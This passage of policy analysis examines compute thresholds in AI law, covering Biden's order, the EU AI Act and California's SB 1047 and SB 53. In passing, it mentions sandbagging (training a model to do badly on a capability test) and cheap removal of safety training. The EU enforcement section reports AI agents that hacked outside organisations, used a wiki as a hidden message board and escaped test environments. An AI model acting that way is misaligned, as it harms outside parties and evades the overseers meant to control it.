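Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds in general, were unsure about the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Researchers had not established good scaling laws for specialised biological tools, whose abilities depend much more on data quality. These tools also need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many developers can build them. If 10^26 operations cost $285 million, then 10^23 cost about $285,000 at the same rental prices and computing speeds, which a well-funded university laboratory can afford.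 Heim and Koessler thought a threshold might make more sense for biology-focused large language models such as ESM3, though evidence on scaling was scarce for those too.

Under the order, crossing 10^23 would only have required a company to file reports, so including a harmless protein model would have done little damage. But two of the main arguments for using compute, that it tracks ability and that it spares small developers, are much weaker in biology. Evo 2 was never subject to the reporting requirement because Arc released it a month after the order ended.

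### From reports to export licences

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025 (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Five days earlier, the outgoing administration had published a rule that used 10^26 for a different purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended export controls on advanced chips and created a new one on model weights.

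The new control covered closed-weight models (those whose developers don't publish the parameters) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted that the count included later training such as fine-tuning. The rule required a licence to send these models' weights to any other country, except to qualifying recipients in a list of close allies. The Bureau argued that every export raises the risk of theft or diversion, and that this risk may be greatest for the largest and most advanced models. Officials would judge each application by the destination, the recipient's security, and the model's performance or the amount of computing power involved.

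Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. The Framework instead attached a much stricter requirement to the same threshold, when developers' largest training runs had grown considerably. The licence review would have looked at more than compute, so the threshold still worked partly as a filter. But outside the exempted allies, a company would generally have needed officials' agreement before moving its own model to a data centre abroad if that model was above the threshold.

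No company ever had to comply with the rule. Its main requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, but on May 13 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had treated as second-tier. It contained no criticism of measuring models by compute.

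As of March 2026, the 10^26 control on weights was still on the books but was not being enforced. Commerce had told GAO, the congressional watchdog, that it had only "initiated" the rescission, and that the Framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished making a new rule. GAO accepted this, but found that the instruction not to enforce the Framework was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Commerce sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

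### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

In 2024, while the order was in force, Heim and Koessler argued that a regulator needs some way to decide which models to look at, and that compute has a better mix of features for that job than anything else available. They didn't claim that compute measures risk well.

They consider compute's correlation with capability its most important feature, and its most disputed. Their argument rests on the scaling laws. They add that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more damage even if nobody misuses it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds from the same period, said that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but that the language models at the frontier had consistently been those with the most training compute. That was broadly true when the piece came out,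 and the case for thresholds depends on its staying true.

Compute is also easy to measure and gives a single number, while tests of ability produce many. A test that separates good models from bad ones this year may not do so next year.

Regulators can also learn a model's training compute early, because companies plan large training runs carefully due to their cost and can estimate the total before they start. This allows rules to apply during training. For example, a company that expects to cross the threshold can secure its computers before there is a model to steal. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and forecasts of those abilities are unreliable.

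Outsiders can check a company's figure for training compute. A cloud provider sees how much computing a customer uses without seeing the code or the data, so it could confirm a report without exposing trade secrets. Heim and Koessler suggest that such checks might one day support agreements between states. Checking a claim about a model's abilities would require much more access and probably new tests.

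Heim and Koessler also argue that developers can't easily get around a compute threshold. With a given method, less compute produces a less capable model, so a company that stays below the threshold gives up some capability. It could cheat on a capability test much more easily, by training the model to do badly on it. Better methods do let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler call this natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction is fair to developers, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the threshold misses the model in either case.

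Finally, compute tracks cost. Only rich companies can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price of 10^26 operations falls tenfold in seven years.

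They still think the number should only trigger scrutiny, and that the choice of safeguards should be based on test results. They also think most AI law should ignore compute, because even a small model can do harm if it makes biased hiring decisions or leaks private data. They approved of section 4.2 because it mainly required companies to report information. Their one reservation was that a company should be able to relax its security measures after showing that a model is safe enough.

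### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models, when she published her essay in July 2024. She grants that counting operations has advantages, since the count doesn't depend on the brand of chip and cloud companies could help check it. But she concludes that compute thresholds as implemented are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant challenges but paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for. If the thresholds only need to work as a first filter, some of her objections are much weaker.

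Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, clearly outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out seven months earlier, in 2023. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Hooker credits better data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use. She adds that a new architecture could change the relationship between compute and ability again and make any existing threshold irrelevant.

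These comparisons measure models by parameters, while the thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so the small model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the large one 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute, although it has 22 times as many parameters. BLOOM, another large model that lost to small ones in Hooker's comparisons, had 176 billion parameters but only about 366 billion training tokens, and took roughly half as much compute as Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B still beat Falcon with a fifth of the compute after seven months, a big gain in efficiency, which shows that a fixed number of operations doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. But none of Hooker's small models was close to GPT-4, so the comparisons don't show that the best models of 2024 came from small training runs.

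This objection is therefore a limited problem for a filter that aims only at the best models of the moment. It is more serious if some absolute level of ability is dangerous, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon. Within a few years, efficiency gains will allow models with that ability to be trained with less compute than the threshold, and more people will be able to afford to train them. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to lower thresholds over time, but they also recognize that a lower threshold covers many small developers whom the regulator would rather leave alone.

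Hooker's second argument is that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws reliably predict only the loss. The evidence for particular abilities is mixed. Code writing improves fairly regularly with scale, but other abilities improve erratically, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. Policymakers need predictions for models trained with several orders of magnitude more compute, where the method is weakest. She concludes that science gives little support for sorting models into levels of risk at an exact number of operations.

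This objection would be decisive against a law that treated every model above 10^26 operations as dangerous. It is much weaker against a reporting duty, because not knowing what larger models will be able to do is a good reason to examine them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that regulators impose such duties because models might be risky, not because they are known to be. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist quoted by KSL, asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to need a model trained with 10^26 operations. Under the executive order, the developer would have reported the model and continued working on it. But defending the threshold as a filter doesn't show where to set it, so Hooker's point still applies to the choice of number.

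Her argument is stronger for abilities that a model gains outside the counted training. A developer can have a model write out its reasoning, produce many answers and keep the best, search a library of documents, or read whole books as part of the prompt. She cites estimates that some of these techniques give gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A long prompt could also contain sensitive biological data that was not in the model's training data. Conversely, safety training can make a model much less dangerous without lowering its compute count.

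The filter can handle a safe model above the threshold, which simply passes its tests. It can't help with a model that becomes dangerous below the threshold, since nobody is required to test it. Heim and Koessler accept the range of 5 to 20 but doubt that such techniques let a model overtake several generations of larger ones. They argue that everyone can use the techniques and that some work better on larger models, so the ranking should stay roughly the same. They suggest that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower as a buffer, though this wouldn't cover the top of the range. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models soon tested the prediction that the ranking would hold. Current thresholds still don't capture the gains from such techniques, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to police computing.

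Some of Hooker's objections concern how to count operations, which the order never specified. If one company publishes a partly trained model and another continues the training, it isn't clear whose operations count. It is also unclear how to count operations for several models that a developer trains separately and combines at the end, or for a group of agents that work together. She quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Heim and Koessler think the details of counting are not critical when the compute of the largest runs grows fourfold a year. That is right for models far from the threshold, but the details matter for a developer who has used 9 × 10^25 operations and wants to stay below 10^26.

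Better drafting could settle most of these questions about what to count. The Diffusion Framework, for example, said that fine-tuning counted. For mixture-of-experts models, Hooker recommends counting every expert rather than only the active ones, but the standard count already includes the work done on every expert, because it multiplies the parameters active for each token by the total number of tokens. Groups of models and agents are harder to cover because their abilities may depend on how someone connects them after training, and no rule about counting operations in a single model can capture that.

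Hooker also questions the priorities behind the thresholds. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these problems appear far below 10^25 operations. In 2024 almost no model in use crossed either threshold, so governments with few technical staff were preparing for future risks while existing models did harm. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face similarly told the Associated Press that what a widely used product does to society has little to do with its compute. Heim and Koessler would answer that other laws should deal with those harms. That is a good answer where such laws exist, but governments would still have to decide how to divide a small staff between existing harms and future risks.

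She proposes replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones. She argues that fixed limits work for quantities that behave much the same from year to year, such as birth weight or blood alcohol, but the compute of AI models is very unevenly distributed and the distribution keeps shifting. She compares her proposal to the European Union's poverty-risk line, which is set at 60 percent of the median income so that it rises with wages. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked by an index of several measures that might include tests for specific dangers. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* repeats the main recommendations for policymakers.

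The case for updating the threshold is strong. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected, as its median estimate, that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with the yearly increase also growing. A threshold meant to cover a few unprecedented models would by then cover many more. Heim and Koessler also support updating it, and the order directed Commerce to do so, so "hard-coded" is not quite a fair description. Trump revoked the order before it became clear whether Commerce would have kept the threshold current.

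A percentile threshold is hard to apply, however, because a developer can't know before training whether a model will be in the top tenth of a year's releases. The answer also depends on how many minor models the regulator includes in the ranking. Heim and Koessler mention another moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If that figure were public, a company could check before training whether its model would cross the threshold. This threshold would adjust for growth in spending but not for better methods, so it would address only half of Hooker's complaint.

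The federal government later tried a definition without a numerical threshold. The voluntary review framework that the White House showed to companies in August 2026 defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. In a comment quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, Ball had earlier bet that officials were classifying their benchmarking process to hide that they would never agree on a better threshold than 10^26 FLOP.

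## The EU AI Act: 10^25 as a presumption that can be rebutted

Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, the legal test is whether a general-purpose model is about as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the developer can try to show otherwise. The law covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

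### The test and the presumption

Article 51 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. Systemic risk here means a risk that comes specifically from the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A model can enter the class because it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. It can also enter because the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

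The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, like the everyday meaning of "frontier". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that the term does not refer to a fixed level and that the Commission expects that level to change as models improve. Because a developer can't apply such a test before training, Article 51 adds the presumption at 10^25. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that training compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the law took effect.

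Training compute above 10^25 FLOP shifts the burden of proof to the developer. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is mediocre, its developer has to show that. The law makes no presumption about a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, even though it may be as good as the leading models.

Under the guidelines, a model belongs to the class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, so the developer of that smaller model would owe the extra duties. But the Commission also considers that developers currently have to notify it only if their model crosses 10^25 or they make a very large modification to a model already in the class. On this reading, the smaller model's developer would not have to tell the Commission about it. Article 52 can be read more broadly, as requiring notification whenever a model meets the capability test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice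 can settle what the article means.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It would do so by delegated act, a secondary law that the Commission writes and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. In its published answers on the subject, the Commission mentions both adjusting the value and adding further thresholds. It could also add benchmarks, which would give developers of models below 10^25 a clearer test to apply.

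### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

The Act calls the responsible company the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. A provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 has two weeks to notify the Commission, so it can do so long before the model is finished. The provider must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep tracking the total during training and afterwards.

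Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a provider can submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most obvious argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission's guidelines suggest supporting this with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, with forecasts based on smaller models, like those Meta made for Llama 3.1. Officials also want details of the model's architecture, its data and the tools it will use. They will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, and will accept the argument only if the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

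A provider can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safety measures. If a model could help someone make a weapon but is trained to refuse, the Commission still regards it as posing the risk, and treats the refusal training as one way to meet the duties that follow. This is sensible, since safeguards can fail and users can sometimes remove them. But it means the procedure classifies models by what they can do, and leaves the question of how dangerous they are in practice for later.

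Suppose a company trains a new model in late 2026 with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same amount as Llama 3.1 405B, and it performs about as well. The company has to notify the Commission, but it would have a strong case for an exemption because the leading models are now far better. The extra duties apply while officials consider the case. If they accept it, the duties end on the day they inform the company, which must notify them again if the facts change substantially. If they are inclined to reject it, the company can see a draft of the decision and respond first.

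The presumption places a heavier burden on the provider than the first filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, because the AI Act imposes the full set of duties at the threshold and then lets the provider rebut the presumption. A company whose harmless model crosses the threshold therefore faces months of compliance work on top of the tests.

### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can also add a model to the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider. The list in Prighter's *Annex XIII* includes the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Other criteria concern the model's measured abilities, autonomy, access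 to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Training compute can't serve as a proxy for the criteria about reach. If a large part of European business depended on a cheap model, its failure could do a lot of damage, even if it were much less capable than the best models. The annex also lists compute, but only as one of several criteria.

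A provider must take on the duties as soon as the Commission informs it of the designation. If it has new reasons, it can ask for a new assessment after six months and every six months after that. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold without its provider notifying the Commission. The duties then apply retrospectively from the moment the model qualified, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

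Designation partly answers Hooker's objection that a compute filter can't catch a dangerous model below the threshold. It should work reasonably well for a famous model that outsiders have tested for months. It is less help with a model that few people have examined. The Commission gets no notification below the threshold, so someone inside the company or on the Scientific Panel would have to alert it to the danger.

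### Which models are general-purpose, and which computation counts

Only general-purpose models can have systemic risk under the Act. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission decided that it couldn't list all the relevant tasks, so its guidelines use compute here as well. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

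The 10^23 figure comes from another passage in the Act's preamble, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the formula 6ND, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. Officials raised the figure after concluding that the smaller models among their examples were academic and non-profit research projects, which the law was not meant to cover.

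This criterion is only an indication, and it can be wrong in either direction. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech. It generates text and used ten times the 10^23 threshold, but it isn't general-purpose because it does only one task. Models that only play chess or predict the weather aren't general-purpose either. By the same reasoning, the protein model ESM3 and the DNA model Evo 2 would almost certainly fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, although both were well above the biological threshold in Biden's order. A model below 10^23 can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

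For the 10^25 presumption, Recital 111 has a broad rule on what to count. It includes all computation meant to improve the model's abilities before deployment, and names pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model writes. The inclusion of synthetic data can matter a great deal, as a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters shows. Its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, of which Llama 3.1 405B wrote 5 trillion:

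| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating the synthetic data | 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) | 4.05 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.04 × 10^25 |

The training run alone would put the model comfortably below the threshold, but including the compute used to generate the synthetic data puts it just above. The developer can calculate this total from a few known numbers, whereas the compute used in the long reinforcement-learning runs behind later reasoning models is much harder to count.

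Under the guidelines, a company also can't split one model into several. Everything it does to a model after the start of the main pretraining run, including work after release, counts as part of the same model's life. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's note, concludes that smaller, more efficient variants still count as general-purpose if the larger model they came from did. The guidelines are in some tension with the recital, which counts computation before deployment, because they call for providers to keep monitoring the total throughout a model's life. A company that keeps training a model after release would therefore be wise to keep counting the computation it uses.

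### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission considers a company that modifies somebody else's model to be the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a legal publisher takes Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and continues training the model on its own documents. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the publisher will have used a third of Meta's compute, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, once it has trained on a third as many tokens, or 5.2 trillion.

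If the publisher stops at 2 trillion tokens, it has used

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

or about 13 percent of the original total, and does not become a provider. If it goes on past 5.2 trillion, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It then has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of extra duties. Its documentation and copyright duties cover only its own changes and data. At the speed and rent used earlier for Meta's H100s, with the allowance for failed runs, reaching the line would cost about $36 million. The Commission accepts that few modifications are likely to meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

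If the publisher doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same 2 trillion tokens would put the publisher over this threshold. So whether a modifier becomes a provider can depend on how much the original developer has published, which is unrelated to the modified model's risk.

The rule also leaves a small gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25. But the addition is only 31 percent of the original, so it is unclear whether either company has to notify anyone.

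The larger weakness is that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's risk. Training a model on several trillion tokens of court records may barely change its systemic risk, while removing its safety training could change it a lot using a tiny fraction of the original compute. Erben and colleagues put all of Llama's supervised fine-tuning at around 1 percent of pretraining compute. The Commission's underlying principle would cover the removal of safety training because it mentions systemic risk. The one-third criterion would not, and a company that removed the safeguards could plausibly say it had relied on the guidelines.

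### The duties, and enforcement in late 2026

Providers of all general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of this, but lose the exemption if they have systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, systemic-risk status adds four duties:

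- evaluating the model with up-to-date methods, including red-team tests
- assessing and reducing systemic risks at EU level
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them without undue delay
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

A provider can meet these duties by following a code of practice, or it can show that it meets them in another way. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

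The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test models and order a provider to reduce risks. It can fine a provider 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also fine a provider for giving a misleading answer to a request for information (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer its own commitments.

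The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A few days later, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models.

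By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and this exclusion may apply to a model in a company's own tests. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle begins at pretraining, and providers of systemic-risk models are expected to manage risks from then on. The guidelines also count some internal use as putting a model on the market, for example if the use is essential to a service the company sells. A model could therefore be far above 10^25 and it could still be unclear whether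 the Act covers it when it does harm.

The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, including that summer's amendments to the Act. Those amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring, but did not change enforcement against model providers. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a successful rebuttal, a designation, or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish. The Commission may have kept some decisions confidential, but without a public record, outsiders can't yet judge how hard the presumption is to rebut or whether the Commission is willing to designate models below the threshold.

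### How many models cross the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more AI models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning tried to forecast how many. They fitted their forecasting model to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in a database of notable AI models from the research group Epoch AI.

They first projected the total computation the world would use for AI. One source implied growth of 6.3 times a year and another 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for an average of 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

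The next step was to divide this training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, about 90 percent of each year's training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9 percent to models in the next factor of ten down, and so on. The size of the largest model was uncertain, so its share of the year's training compute was allowed to vary between 5 and 50 percent. A simulation then drew models at random from each size range until it used up the available compute. Running the simulation 1,000 times gave a spread of outcomes.

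The table gives their median forecasts, with the range that contained 90 percent of the simulations. The first two rows are running totals of all models released by the end of each year. The last row counts only that year's new models.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
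| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The medians are about 22 models crossing 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. By the end of 2028, the higher threshold covers more models than the lower one did at the end of 2026.

The method's ranges for 2020 to 2023 included every observed count, but this is limited support because the model was fitted to those same years. The count for the end of 2024 is a better test because it was not used in the fit. The median forecast was 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24. However, that forecast still relied on 2024 data for the size of the year's largest training run.

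In April 2025, Epoch AI counted 30 models above 10^25, six of them released in the previous two months, and 2 above 10^26. At that rate of three new models a month, the total above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025 and about 90 by the end of 2026, both in the upper half of the forecast ranges. This is only a simple extrapolation from two busy months, but it gives no reason to think the forecast was too high.

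The number of models under the AI Act could still be lower than forecast. The forecast includes models that their developers never offer in Europe, as well as image and video generators, some of which may be too narrow to count. The Act could also discourage companies from releasing models there. But the number could also be higher, because Epoch AI's database leaves out obscure models and the forecast ignores companies that modify existing ones.

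Jack Clark had predicted in March 2024 that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it expected when it drafted the law. He argued that few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. The growth in models above 10^25 supports the general direction of his prediction. There were 4 at the end of 2023, shortly after negotiators agreed on the Act, and about 16 months later there were 30. The evidence for companies is weaker, since one developer can release several models a year and the Commission has published no list. The 30-odd providers that received requests in August 2026 include some with only ordinary general-purpose models. Clark also gave no figure for what the EU had expected, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

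More models mean more work for the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The threshold also adds work because it is fixed, while the legal test behind it is relative. As the best models pull ahead, providers will have a good case that more of the models just above 10^25 are not among the most advanced, and officials will have to decide each case individually.

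A relative threshold, such as the tenth of the largest training run's compute that Heim and Koessler mention, avoids much of this. In the version that Kumar and Manning examined, if the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next three months would be 5 × 10^25. The median forecast then stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to examine. If the threshold is about a third of the largest run, the forecast stays at 6 to 8.

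Kumar and Manning point out that whether that stability is good depends on where the danger comes from. If some fixed level of ability is dangerous, a rising threshold would release later models from scrutiny even though they had reached that level. A relative threshold would fit EU law better than the present one does, because the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. However, it would be hard to set because developers often keep the size of their largest training runs secret. The Commission is in a better position than most, since every notification has to include that figure, but it would have to publish the resulting threshold for other companies to know whether they had crossed it.

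## The laws of California, New York and Illinois: 10^26 combined with money

The EU lets a developer argue that a large model is not among the best, while California, New York and Illinois narrow their laws by the developer's revenue. All three states start from 10^26 operations, the number in Biden's executive order, and put the heavier duties only on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California's first attempt, in 2024, used the cost of training instead of revenue.

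### SB 1047 and the $100 million condition

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

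An earlier version of SB 1047 had no cost condition. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it covered any model above 10^26 operations and any model its developer expected to be about as capable as a 10^26 model would have been in 2024. The capability clause would have kept the bill useful as methods improved, but it required developers to predict how capable a model would be. The amendment removed the clause, so a developer who reached the same capability with half the computation would be exempt.

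The cost condition protected smaller companies from a different change, the falling price of computation. Supporters of the bill had treated 10^26 operations and $100 million as roughly equivalent, and in 2024 they were. That many operations cost $70 million on Clark's assumptions, without the allowance for failed runs, and about $190 million at Meta's speed and the October 2026 rental price. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the $190 million will fall to $100 million in about two years. From then on, only the cost condition would matter, and the number of operations a developer could use without being covered would double every 2.1 years.

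From 2027, a state agency could have changed SB 1047's 10^26 threshold but not its $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation, as the law blog Inside Global Tech pointed out. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* likewise told worried developers that only a new law could extend the bill to anyone who spent less. But better methods and cheaper chips would have reduced the cost of training models of a given ability, moving them out of the bill's reach.

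The threshold was lower for modifying an existing model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. At the prices above, that much compute costs between $21 million and $57 million, so the cost condition would have made no difference at first. The compute threshold is a little under a third of 10^26, close to the one-third share that the European Commission later chose for modifications. But it was a fixed number, so it would have been only 3 percent of the compute used to train a model with 10^27 operations.

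A copy with less fine-tuning counted as a "derivative", and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. Taken literally, though, the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude a copy whose safeguards had been removed cheaply. The drafters presumably meant to include such copies, because other clauses required developers to guard against unsafe modifications.

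Before training a model above the thresholds, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. These duties went much further than the reports that Biden's order required at the same number of operations.

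### Newsom's veto and the reply

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not account for how people used a model, for example whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

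Wiener replied that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Before the veto, the bill's supporters had made their case for starting with large models on a web page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* They argued that models above the threshold would be substantially more powerful than any that existed, and that their developers should invest in basic precautions such as safety testing before release.

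Newsom's point is a good one for biology, as the viruses designed with Evo 1 showed, and SB 1047 had no separate biological threshold like the one in Biden's order. But his point supports adding a rule for specialised models, and the veto only blocked the proposed duties for large models.

The legislature later partly accepted the argument in the findings at the start of SB 53, the law that replaced the bill. It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

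### What SB 53 counts as a frontier model

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and policy experts. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify," in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks the disclosures. In July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing, to follow that advice. He said in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the provisions would apply only to a few well-resourced companies and the most advanced models. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

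SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as the bill Newsom rejected. It differs mainly in its duties, which are to publish and report. The law still does nothing about small specialised models, so either Newsom cared less about that gap than his veto message suggested, or he thought it mattered less in a lighter law.

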